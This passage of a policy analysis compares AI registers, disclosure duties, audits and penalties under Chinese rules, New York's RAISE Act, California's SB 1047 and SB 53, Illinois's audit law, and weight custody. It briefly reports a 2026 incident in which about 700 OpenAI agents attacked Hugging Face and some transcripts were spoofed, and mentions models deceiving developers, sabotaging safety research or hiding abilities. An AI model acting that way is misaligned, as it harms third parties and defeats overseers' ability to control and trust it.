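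If an app displayed an unrelated company's filing number, anyone who checked the list would see the wrong name. It would be much harder to catch an app that displayed the number of a well-known filed model but sent users' questions to a cheaper, unfiled one, because the number would be real and users could not see which model had answered. Officials, unlike ordinary customers, could ask the filed model's developer whether it had received any traffic from the app.

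### What a filing is evidence of

Outsiders can arguably learn more from a Chinese filing than from a developer's unverified report, because officials at two levels have examined the service and at least the provincial office has used it. A company that lied about its model's answers would risk being caught during the test, but not under McKernon and colleagues' design.

The other view is that the system mainly certifies that content is under political control. McKernon and colleagues describe the Chinese register as primarily a tool for keeping algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims. The rights group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reports that political requirements increasingly shape the design of Chinese AI systems.

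The standard strongly supports this view. It requires at least 50 test questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. So 850 of the minimum 1,130 questions, about three quarters, concern socialist values and discrimination. Some of these questions cover terrorism and racial hatred, which would matter in any country. But the list of 31 risks doesn't specifically mention helping someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, which are among the main worries behind the American and European rules.

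The testing probably makes an entry more reliable, but only about what officials test. A Chinese hospital could use the entry to confirm that its supplier may legally offer the service. An insurer covering theft of model weights would learn nothing from it about how the developer protects them, nor would a foreign government learn anything about the size of the training run.

### Models that need not file

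The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. According to Mondaq's analysis, a tool open only to employees normally needs neither filing nor registration, though laws on personal data and trade secrets still apply. A service offered only to customers abroad also appears to be exempt.

The Measures apply to services, and a file of weights is not obviously a service, so it is less clear whether a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download must file. Someone who downloads an unfiled model and offers it to the Chinese public from their own servers would normally have to file it, but the original developer might not have to if it offered no service in China itself. The 2026 campaign's targets included poor safety management of open-source models, so officials evidently believe they can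 regulate such models.

The filing duty also covers models that run on customers' own devices. In September 2026 the CAC announced filings for on-device phone services from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). The standard requires such services to keep safety logs and to update their blocked keywords whenever the phone is online. Each phone that runs such a model holds a copy of its weights, so a list of every holder would be impractical.

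## New York's register of large frontier developers

New York's register will name companies, which can join without anyone examining their models, whereas China's lists name services that officials have tested. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals with catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as expert help in making a biological weapon. Section 1428 of the act makes a current disclosure statement a condition of operating in the state. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will keep the register.

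### What a company must file

Under the New York State Senate's text of section 1428, the statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the addresses of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- its owners above a set share
- three contact persons, the first of whom handles questions from government.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the company's shares trade publicly, the statement must name only those who own at least 50%. An investor with 30% of a private developer would not be named in its next statement if the company went public. US securities law already makes most holders of more than 5% of a listed company disclose their stakes, so this difference matters less than it seems to.

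A developer must renew its statement every two years and file again when ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else, but the statement has no field for models. A developer that sold a model could therefore file a new statement identical to the old one, and an official would learn of the sale only by asking why the developer had renewed early.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 bill that contains the whole act, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A company that bought finished weights and only ran them would not meet that definition, however large its revenue. It therefore might not have to file, and the register could stop covering a model once it was sold.

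### What outsiders can confirm

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact persons. The list need only include names, although the exclusion of contacts suggests that legislators thought it might include more. The act exempts incident reports and risk assessments from the state's public-records law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist or claimant could therefore probably request a disclosure statement, subject to that law's general exceptions.

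A hospital could use the list to confirm that its supplier has filed, but not to find out what it has trained. McKernon and colleagues' design would require customers to check the list, but the act does not, so an unregistered developer would not automatically lose business.

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on its own website. The register has no entries for individual models, so this report is the closest equivalent. It gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. The act does not require the report to state how much computation was used in training, even though that amount determines whether the model is covered.

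The state does not have to keep a copy of these reports either. To find out what a developer had said about a model two years earlier, a court would depend on the developer's records or someone else's archive. DIGIT can make rules that require more filings, and it could sensibly start by collecting dated copies of the reports.

### Risk summaries and incident reports

Large developers must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, says the department currently wants them within 30 days after the end of each quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April.

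This covers models that a developer never releases, which many of the other schemes miss. But the company only has to summarise the assessments it has made, so a company that assesses little will have little to report. The summaries are confidential. DIGIT may pass them to other government bodies, but customers and insurers have no right to see them.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the 24-hour warning does not replace the report to the state. The public can also report suspected incidents.

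Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model and nobody was hurt, this clause would not require the developer to report the theft, although insurers and other governments would want to know about it immediately. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require a report even if nobody had been injured.

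Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. It is unclear whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have qualified. No injury was reported, so it would probably depend on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI itself and how much danger that revealed.

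From 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Insurers could use these totals to follow trends, but a theft that injured nobody might not be counted.

### What developers must publish about protecting weights

Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, including a detailed description of how it protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers. The act does not define that term. Infobae takes it to mean the weights of models that have not yet been launched, but it could also mean any weights that the developer has not made public, including those behind a chatbot already on sale. The second reading seems better, since a thief would gain just as much from stealing those weights.

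The framework is more useful to an insurer than the register is, because the law requires a developer to follow its framework and not to make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. If the framework requires two employees to approve every transfer of weights and the developer lets one employee approve one alone, the state can seek a penalty.

This also gives developers a reason to promise very little. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate access controls" than a promise to require two approvals. A developer can also redact details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. An insurer could make access to the unredacted text a condition of cover.

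### Whether the penalties are large enough

The register has its own penalty of $1,000 a day. A full year's penalty, $365,000, is 0.073% of the $500 million in revenue above which a company must file. DIGIT can impose the penalty, after notice and a hearing, on a developer that fails to file or fails to correct false information. The law doesn't specify when the daily penalty starts for false information. If it starts at filing, a developer caught after two years would owe $730,000. If it starts when DIGIT points out the error, a developer that corrected it within 30 days would owe at most $30,000.

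The Attorney General can seek the act's larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These cover false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework, missing documents and incident reports, and failure to follow the framework. They might also cover a false disclosure statement, because a statement with false information is arguably not a "compliant document", but the wording is disputable.

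By the first section's inequality, a $1 million fine cannot by itself deter a lie worth more than $1 million, even if the state catches every liar (p = 1). If it catches one in five, the fine deters only lies worth less than $200,000.

Repeated false filings could raise the fine. A developer that concealed the same danger in every quarterly summary would make four false statements a year. If a court treated each as a separate violation, with a maximum of $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one, the total could reach $10 million after one year and $22 million after two. Frequent reports may therefore deter a continuing lie better than one large filing would, though a court might treat the whole concealment as a single violation.

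As with the proposed federal register, low fines matter less for the disclosure statement, because other records would quickly expose a false name or address. The main exception is ownership, because an investor who wanted to stay hidden might be worth far more to a private company than $365,000 a year in fines.

Some companies may also be tempted not to file, because registered developers must share DIGIT's running costs. The state budget provides $10.4 million to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If ten developers shared that sum equally, each would pay $1.04 million a year. An unregistered developer caught after a year would owe its share plus $365,000, or $1.405 million. Counting only these payments, filing is cheaper if the chance of being caught is above 1.04/1.405, or about 74%.

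The chance is close to 100% for a company as well known as OpenAI, but it could be far lower for one that earned its revenue from other products and trained one large model for its own use. Registered developers would have some reason to report such a company, because they pay more when it doesn't register. If nine companies paid instead of ten, each share would rise from $1.04 million to about $1.16 million.

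Section 1428 makes filing a condition of operating, but it does not give DIGIT an express power to shut down a developer that does not file. The Attorney General has wider powers under other laws. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less must also publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements about risk, but the act's penalties for breaking those duties apply only to large developers.

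### How the 2025 text became the 2026 text

The legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with one modelled largely on California's law.

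Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the original definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) the original audit. Willkie (2025), a law firm, gives the original penalties. The main changes were:

| Subject | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations |
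| Companies with the fullest duties | Over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Stolen weights | Reportable if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if the theft causes death or injury |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
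| Register | None | Disclosure statement, public list and fee |

Outsiders can check a developer's revenue more easily than its computing costs. *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, explains that under the 2025 text a developer would have calculated those costs from published cloud prices, using its own reasonable assessment. The run in the first section used 30,000 chips for 10^7 seconds, or about 83 million chip-hours. It would cost $167 million at $2 an hour and be covered, but at $1.15 an hour the same run would cost $96 million and fall outside the law, although the model would be just as capable. Revenue appears in accounts that auditors check and that lenders and tax authorities read.

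Removing the distillation clause mostly affects which models the law covers. The small distilled model in the section on Europe took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifteenth as much as that run, so it would cost about $11 million at $2 an hour. The 2025 text would have covered this model, but the 2026 text does not because the model used less than a tenth of the compute threshold. Its developer would still have to register because of the large run behind it, but would not have to publish a transparency report for the distilled model.

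According to the National Law Review, the 2025 text prohibited knowing falsehoods and omissions in any document produced under the act. Under the 2026 text, a developer can break the rule without knowing that a statement is false, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But the rule now covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework, so it probably does not cover a lie about who owns the company.

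Removing the audit probably hurt the reliability of the records more than cutting the fines did. An auditor would have compared the developer's safety documents with its practice every year, without waiting for an accident or a whistleblower. In return, New York gained a specialised office and regular confidential reports, which may help if the office has enough staff to scrutinise the reports.

### Registering developers instead of models

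In June 2025, the month New York's legislature passed the first bill, the Carnegie Endowment published a paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan that argued for regulating large developers instead of models. New York still uses the kind of compute threshold they criticised, but its register covers companies. A company belongs on it if one of its training runs has crossed the threshold and its revenue is high enough.

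Because New York registers developers rather than individual models, a developer gains less by misreporting the size of later runs. Under the European rules, a developer has to decide for each model whether it has passed 10^25 FLOP. A New York developer whose largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP can't leave the register by understating the size of its next run, although it could avoid publishing a transparency report for that model.

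A register of companies also suits risks that arise from how a whole business operates. A developer may keep the weights of ten models in the same data centres, protected by the same security team. An insurer covering theft would want to assess that team once, and a list of each model's parameter count would not help it much.

However, revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory could train a frontier model for years before it sold anything, and New York would not require it to register. Guha and colleagues expected that regulators would have to track smaller models as these became more capable, which would be difficult with a register of only large companies. A customer also cannot tell from a company's size whether the model inside a product has passed any test.

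Hadfield and McKernon and colleagues proposed entries on individual models rather than companies. It would probably be best to combine the two by attaching a list of models to each company's entry. The company's details would rarely change, and each model would need only a name, a version, a date and a range for its training computation. New York might be able to do this without a new law, since the disclosure statement must contain whatever information DIGIT requires and DIGIT can make rules to implement the act. But developers might challenge a rule that turned a short statement about a company into a record of its training runs.

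Such a rule would also revive Reason Foundation's complaint, in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, that the 2025 bill gave executive agencies too much power, especially by letting the Attorney General decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". The 2026 text dropped that test but gave DIGIT its broad power to make rules. Officials can therefore adapt the register quickly as AI changes, but elected legislators have less say.

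### Opening the register

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, other staff in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the act, and more were due to join. The state had not said how large the office would eventually be.

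The portal opened on 10 November, and developers had until 1 January to register. By late November the state had apparently not named any company that had registered, but with the deadline still more than a month away, this does not indicate resistance. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson said the state could act against companies that failed to register, but the spokesperson would not explain how.

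Hochul launched a state research centre at Binghamton University on the same day. More than 80 scientists will test advanced AI systems there, and the centre will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers might catch a false claim about a released model's abilities, but they could not confirm the size of a training run or identify who had copied the weights.

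On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and the state's other AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will also provide technical expertise to investigators across the office. Ten days later the office was still trying to hire attorneys for the unit, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

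Employees may do more to raise the chance of detection. In September, Attorney General James invited AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. An engineer would know if a company had hidden a test result or lost a copy of its weights, but no official could learn this from a disclosure statement.

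There had apparently been no federal lawsuit against the RAISE Act by late November 2026, though one could still follow once the act is in force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws that conflicted with federal AI policy. The Justice Department announced the task force in January 2026 and merged it into a new Super Intelligence Task Force in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force took over the old one's staff and open matters, but its main stated purpose is to act against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI.

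At the end of October, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill to extend the act, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models, which would bring in laboratories without a public product. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, reports that state-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. This would restore the kind of outside checking that the 2026 text removed. DIGIT could also limit the computing resources a developer used for training, which would require it to know the size of each run.

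## False statements and audits under California and Illinois law

California and Illinois regulate the same large developers as New York, but neither state keeps a register of those companies or their models. Developers write and publish their own records, and California can fine them for false ones. From 2028, Illinois will require them to hire auditors. Early versions of SB 1047, a bill California considered in 2024, would have created something close to a register of models.

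### The certificates in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a planned Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and other models likely to perform equally well.

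Before training such a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. A developer that could do so would have certified this to the division under penalty of perjury and explained why. Otherwise it would have had to adopt safeguards, give the division its written safety protocol, and certify its compliance each year. The chief technology officer or a more senior executive would have signed the annual certificate. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in its June version, would have required that certificate to be made under penalty of perjury too.

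The division would therefore have had a file on almost every new large model, in some cases before training began. But the file would have contained the developer's own judgement of the risk, and the public would have seen only summaries.

The June version would also have counted a developer that wrongly exempted its model in good faith as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. Unlike Hadfield's "off-switch", this would have given developers a reason to correct a false entry.

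### The dispute over perjury

Perjury in California is punishable by up to four years in prison. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this a scare tactic. Perjury requires a knowingly false statement under oath, so a sincere forecast that turned out wrong would not be perjury. Wiener pointed out that people take the same risk when they sign a tax return.

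Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, largely accepted this definition but replied that the certificate required more than facts. An officer would have had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause, and the risk that the developer's protocol would fail to prevent them. The firm predicted that officers would fear prosecution for leaving out a remote disaster, that lawyers would tell them to list every risk they could think of, and that officials would learn little from the list.

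Wiener had the better legal argument. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that a prosecutor would have had to prove that the signer knew the statement was false, and that perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer. But the worry about padding is reasonable, because cautious lawyers do pad documents. Andreessen Horowitz cited a study of financial disclosures, which found that beyond a certain volume, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This supports the claim that padding confuses readers, but it does not show that the threat of perjury charges causes padding, and fear of an ordinary fine might have the same effect.

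Perjury suits statements of fact better than forecasts. An officer can check whether the company ran a test, what the result was and who has a copy of the weights. The officer can only predict whether a model that does not yet exist will be able to help build a weapon, and a jury would struggle to decide whether the officer had believed the prediction. SB 1047 put both kinds of statement under the same oath. Limiting the oath to facts would have answered much of the criticism.

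It would also have kept the main advantage of a perjury penalty, which is that it falls on the person who signs. A company can treat a fine as a business cost, but an executive who might go to prison would probably ask for proof before signing, even if prosecutions were rare.

### The version that passed

On 15 August 2024 Wiener dropped both the perjury penalty and the division. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups sponsoring the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would instead send "statements of compliance" to the Attorney General, and that existing law on false documents would apply. Brookings thought the change might make little difference because perjury convictions are so rare. Brookings is probably right about convictions, but its argument leaves out the effect of a perjury penalty on how carefully executives read what they sign.

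The text that the California Legislature passed later that month still had several ways to make the records more reliable:

- The signing officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the documents they had read and any outsiders they had relied on.
- The developer had to record its safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and keep the results for as long as the model was available plus five years.
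- An auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, with access to unredacted documents.
- Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who used enough computation to train a covered model, and keep records for seven years.

SB 1047's rule for cloud companies would have produced evidence that the developer had not written. It would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones, while the federal plan covered only foreign customers. It would not have helped with a developer that trained its models in its own data centres.

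The fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the $167 million run in the New York example, the maximum fines would have been $16.7 million and about $50 million. However, the state could impose a fine only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If officials discovered a lie before then, they would have had to rely on the general law on false documents.

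Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings.

### What SB 53 requires

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that has been in force since 1 January 2026. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office says SB 53 carries out the recommendations of an expert group Newsom had convened. New York later copied much of the law.

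In California, as in New York, developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. These large developers send confidential summaries of risks from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services.

Developers may redact the published documents on similar terms, such as to protect trade secrets or public safety. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 has no equivalent clause, so the Attorney General would probably have to use ordinary investigative powers to check whether a redaction was justified.

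Like New York's law, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

This makes a violation easier to prove than perjury. Suppose a developer reports that nobody has copied its weights without permission, but has never checked its access logs. If the officer who signed the report believed it, the officer did not commit perjury. The statement could still break SB 53, because making it without checking the logs may have been unreasonable. But the penalty is much milder. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, while New York can seek $3 million for a repeat violation.

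The ban probably does not cover a false figure for training computation unless the figure bears on catastrophic risk. Like New York, California requires developers to report the theft of weights only if somebody dies or is injured. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

### The first public allegation

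The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 little more than a month after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's own scale, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. In a second article five days later, Fortune (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long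 time without supervision. It conceded the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

The Attorney General does not appear to have announced any action over the allegation, so nobody has ruled on which reading is correct. The good-faith exception might protect OpenAI if it wrongly claimed to be following its framework, but the exception covers only statements. If the framework required the safeguards, failing to adopt them would be a separate violation, whatever OpenAI believed.

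The case shows how compulsory publication can help. The Midas Project found an apparent contradiction between OpenAI's published promise and its published account of the model, without access to the company's internal records. Outsiders can make such comparisons without waiting for a regulator, but they cannot detect a lie that the company repeats in both documents.

The dispute also shows a gap in SB 53 that SB 1047 would have partly filled. SB 53 lets developers choose the wording of their promises, and a company that can clarify an ambiguous promise on the day it releases a model has considerable control over whether it has broken that promise. SB 1047 would have required protocols to state their requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them.

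In August 2026, OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must also assess the company's internal controls.

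The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and that the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest bribes, but an auditor may still hope that the developer will hire it again. A hypothetical auditor who earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years would risk $10 million by writing a harsh report, even though each fee is fixed in advance. Experiments with pollution auditors in India suggest that such incentives can badly distort reports.

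SB 1047 had the same weakness, but it would have penalized auditors for knowingly making a material misrepresentation. The wording on amounts is confusing, but it seems to set a maximum of $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations. A $50,000 fine would do little to deter the auditor in this example.

Illinois gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably need. Lawyers differ slightly on the scope of the audit, which Skadden says covers the developer's obligations under the act and DLA Piper (2026) says covers the section on safety frameworks. The difference could decide whether an auditor looks for incidents that the developer should have reported. Latham & Watkins adds that the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", so a clean report would not necessarily mean that the developer had kept every promise.

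The auditor's report must describe the developer's compliance or lack of it and make recommendations. The public will see only a "high-level summary", which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. SB 1047 would have required a redacted copy of the report itself. That is better for readers because redactions show where something is missing, whereas a developer writing a summary can leave out an awkward finding without any sign of the omission.

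Even so, an audit should make lying riskier. In the first section's example, a lie worth $10 million had a one-in-five chance of being detected, so deterring it took $50 million in fines and other losses. If an auditor raised the chance to three in five, about $17 million would be enough. That is still far more than California's maximum fine for one violation, so most of the deterrence would have to come from lost customers and lawsuits, which depend on someone outside the company learning what the auditor found.

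Employees may supply some of the evidence that auditors miss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. Those summaries would make it harder for a director to claim ignorance of a false record.

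### California's register of auditors

California has chosen to register AI auditors rather than AI models. In 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the same day. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

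These laws address the problem that almost anyone can claim to be an AI auditor, whereas accountants have professional bodies and agreed methods. A register at least lets a customer check that an auditor is registered with the state and has accepted its rules.

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 suggest how the register might work, although the signed law may differ. According to LegiPlex, auditors would enrol with the Government Operations Agency before auditing and would give their reports to the companies they audit. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* lists bans on conflicts of interest and on disclosing information without permission, and says the agency would handle reports of misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes minimum standards for audits under state statutes.

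Under that design, the register would improve audits but would not require them. California's SB 53 does not require large developers to hire an auditor either, so a company with something to hide could choose not to. Developers subject to Illinois's law will have to hire one, and they might choose an auditor from California's list to reassure customers.

Losing enrolment could be a much stronger deterrent than a $50,000 fine, because an auditor that depended on this work would lose its income from every client. But somebody would have to discover the bad audit first. If only the auditor and the company that paid for the audit read the report, neither has much reason to complain.

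### Outside access to OpenAI's records

The outside review of OpenAI after the July 2026 Hugging Face incident gives some idea of what an auditor can learn and how much that depends on access. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also worked with two research organisations, Redwood Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

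Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the second review in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, examining events between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The audit laws could copy this practice, so that readers who can't see what was removed at least have an outsider's word that it doesn't change the result.

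The review found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI published its own report the same day and said that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. There is no sign that OpenAI had deliberately given a false number, and the count became more accurate because more people examined the records.

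Raw records can also be misleading. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the reviewers examined were spoofed. An auditor who only confirmed that a developer had kept its logs would miss the spoofing.

The reviewers apparently could not run the model responsible for most of the activity, and had to ask OpenAI for more information when their initial access proved insufficient. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters after both reports came out.

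METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. OpenAI let the reviewers in voluntarily, and another developer could have refused. From 2028 an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to access only what it reasonably needs for a compliance audit. A developer could argue that checking whether it followed its framework doesn't require running its unreleased models or searching its training data.

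## Custody of model weights

New York makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, but neither it nor California or Illinois keeps a list of who has copies. People who want the state to take more interest in the custody of weights may have any of four policies in mind:

- *A register of holders* would list every organisation that has a copy of a model's weights, where it keeps them and on what terms. President Biden's 2023 order asked developers who owned and who possessed their weights. McKernon and colleagues suggest something similar for models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.
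- *Minimum security* would oblige each holder to protect its copy to a set standard. The record would contain the standard the holder claims to meet, and ideally an outsider's report on whether it does. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, wrote the best-known set of standards.
- *Deposit* would place a copy with a trusted body, along with the date and the conditions for releasing it. No government seems to have proposed a general scheme. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal come closest, with their bill to let the Department of Energy demand weights for testing.
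- *Control of transfers* would require a government licence before anyone sent weights to certain countries or people. The record would be the licence file, which names the sender, the recipient, the destination and the model. The US Commerce Department adopted a rule of this kind in January 2025 and never enforced it.

### Why copies are hard to count

Nuclear regulators can keep accounts of dangerous material because a kilogram of plutonium cannot be in two places at once. A plant periodically measures what it has and compares the result with its paperwork, using the equation

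opening stock + receipts = shipments + closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should finish with 105 kg. If its staff find only 104 kg, they have to explain the missing kilogram, which could be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. Reactors create and destroy some of this material, in amounts that physicists can calculate. The plant's shipments should also match the receipts that other plants report, so a false entry usually has to agree with another plant's records to go unnoticed.

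None of this works for weights. A developer that starts the year with four copies and sends one to a cloud company still has four, whereas the equation predicts three. An official could change the equation to allow for copying:

opening copies + copies received + copies made = copies deleted + closing copies

The number of copies made comes from the holder's own logs. If an employee secretly makes a copy and takes it home, it is missing from both sides of the accounts, so they still balance. The owner may never find out. SecurityWeek noted in 2024 that a skilled attacker can get in, take the weights and leave without altering the original file.

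Copying is also quick. A model with 10^12 parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) and would fit on a portable drive. A link carrying 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 13 minutes. The training run in the first section took 116 days.

It isn't obvious what a register of model weights should count. A company that serves a model to the public loads the weights into the memory of many machines, and the number of copies rises and falls with demand. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, some developers have also kept weights on researchers' laptops, although the speaker expected them to confine weights to data centres in future. A register that listed organisations and sites would be much easier to keep accurate than one that listed copies.

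Model weights are probably more like pathogens than plutonium, since they can be copied, much as a laboratory can grow more bacteria from a tiny sample. A register of weight holders could therefore copy the US programme for dangerous pathogens, which lists the people with access and sends inspectors. It could also require both the sender and the recipient to report each transfer, as in nuclear accounting. A company that wanted to hide a transfer would then need the other company to lie as well, although this requirement would not help against theft.

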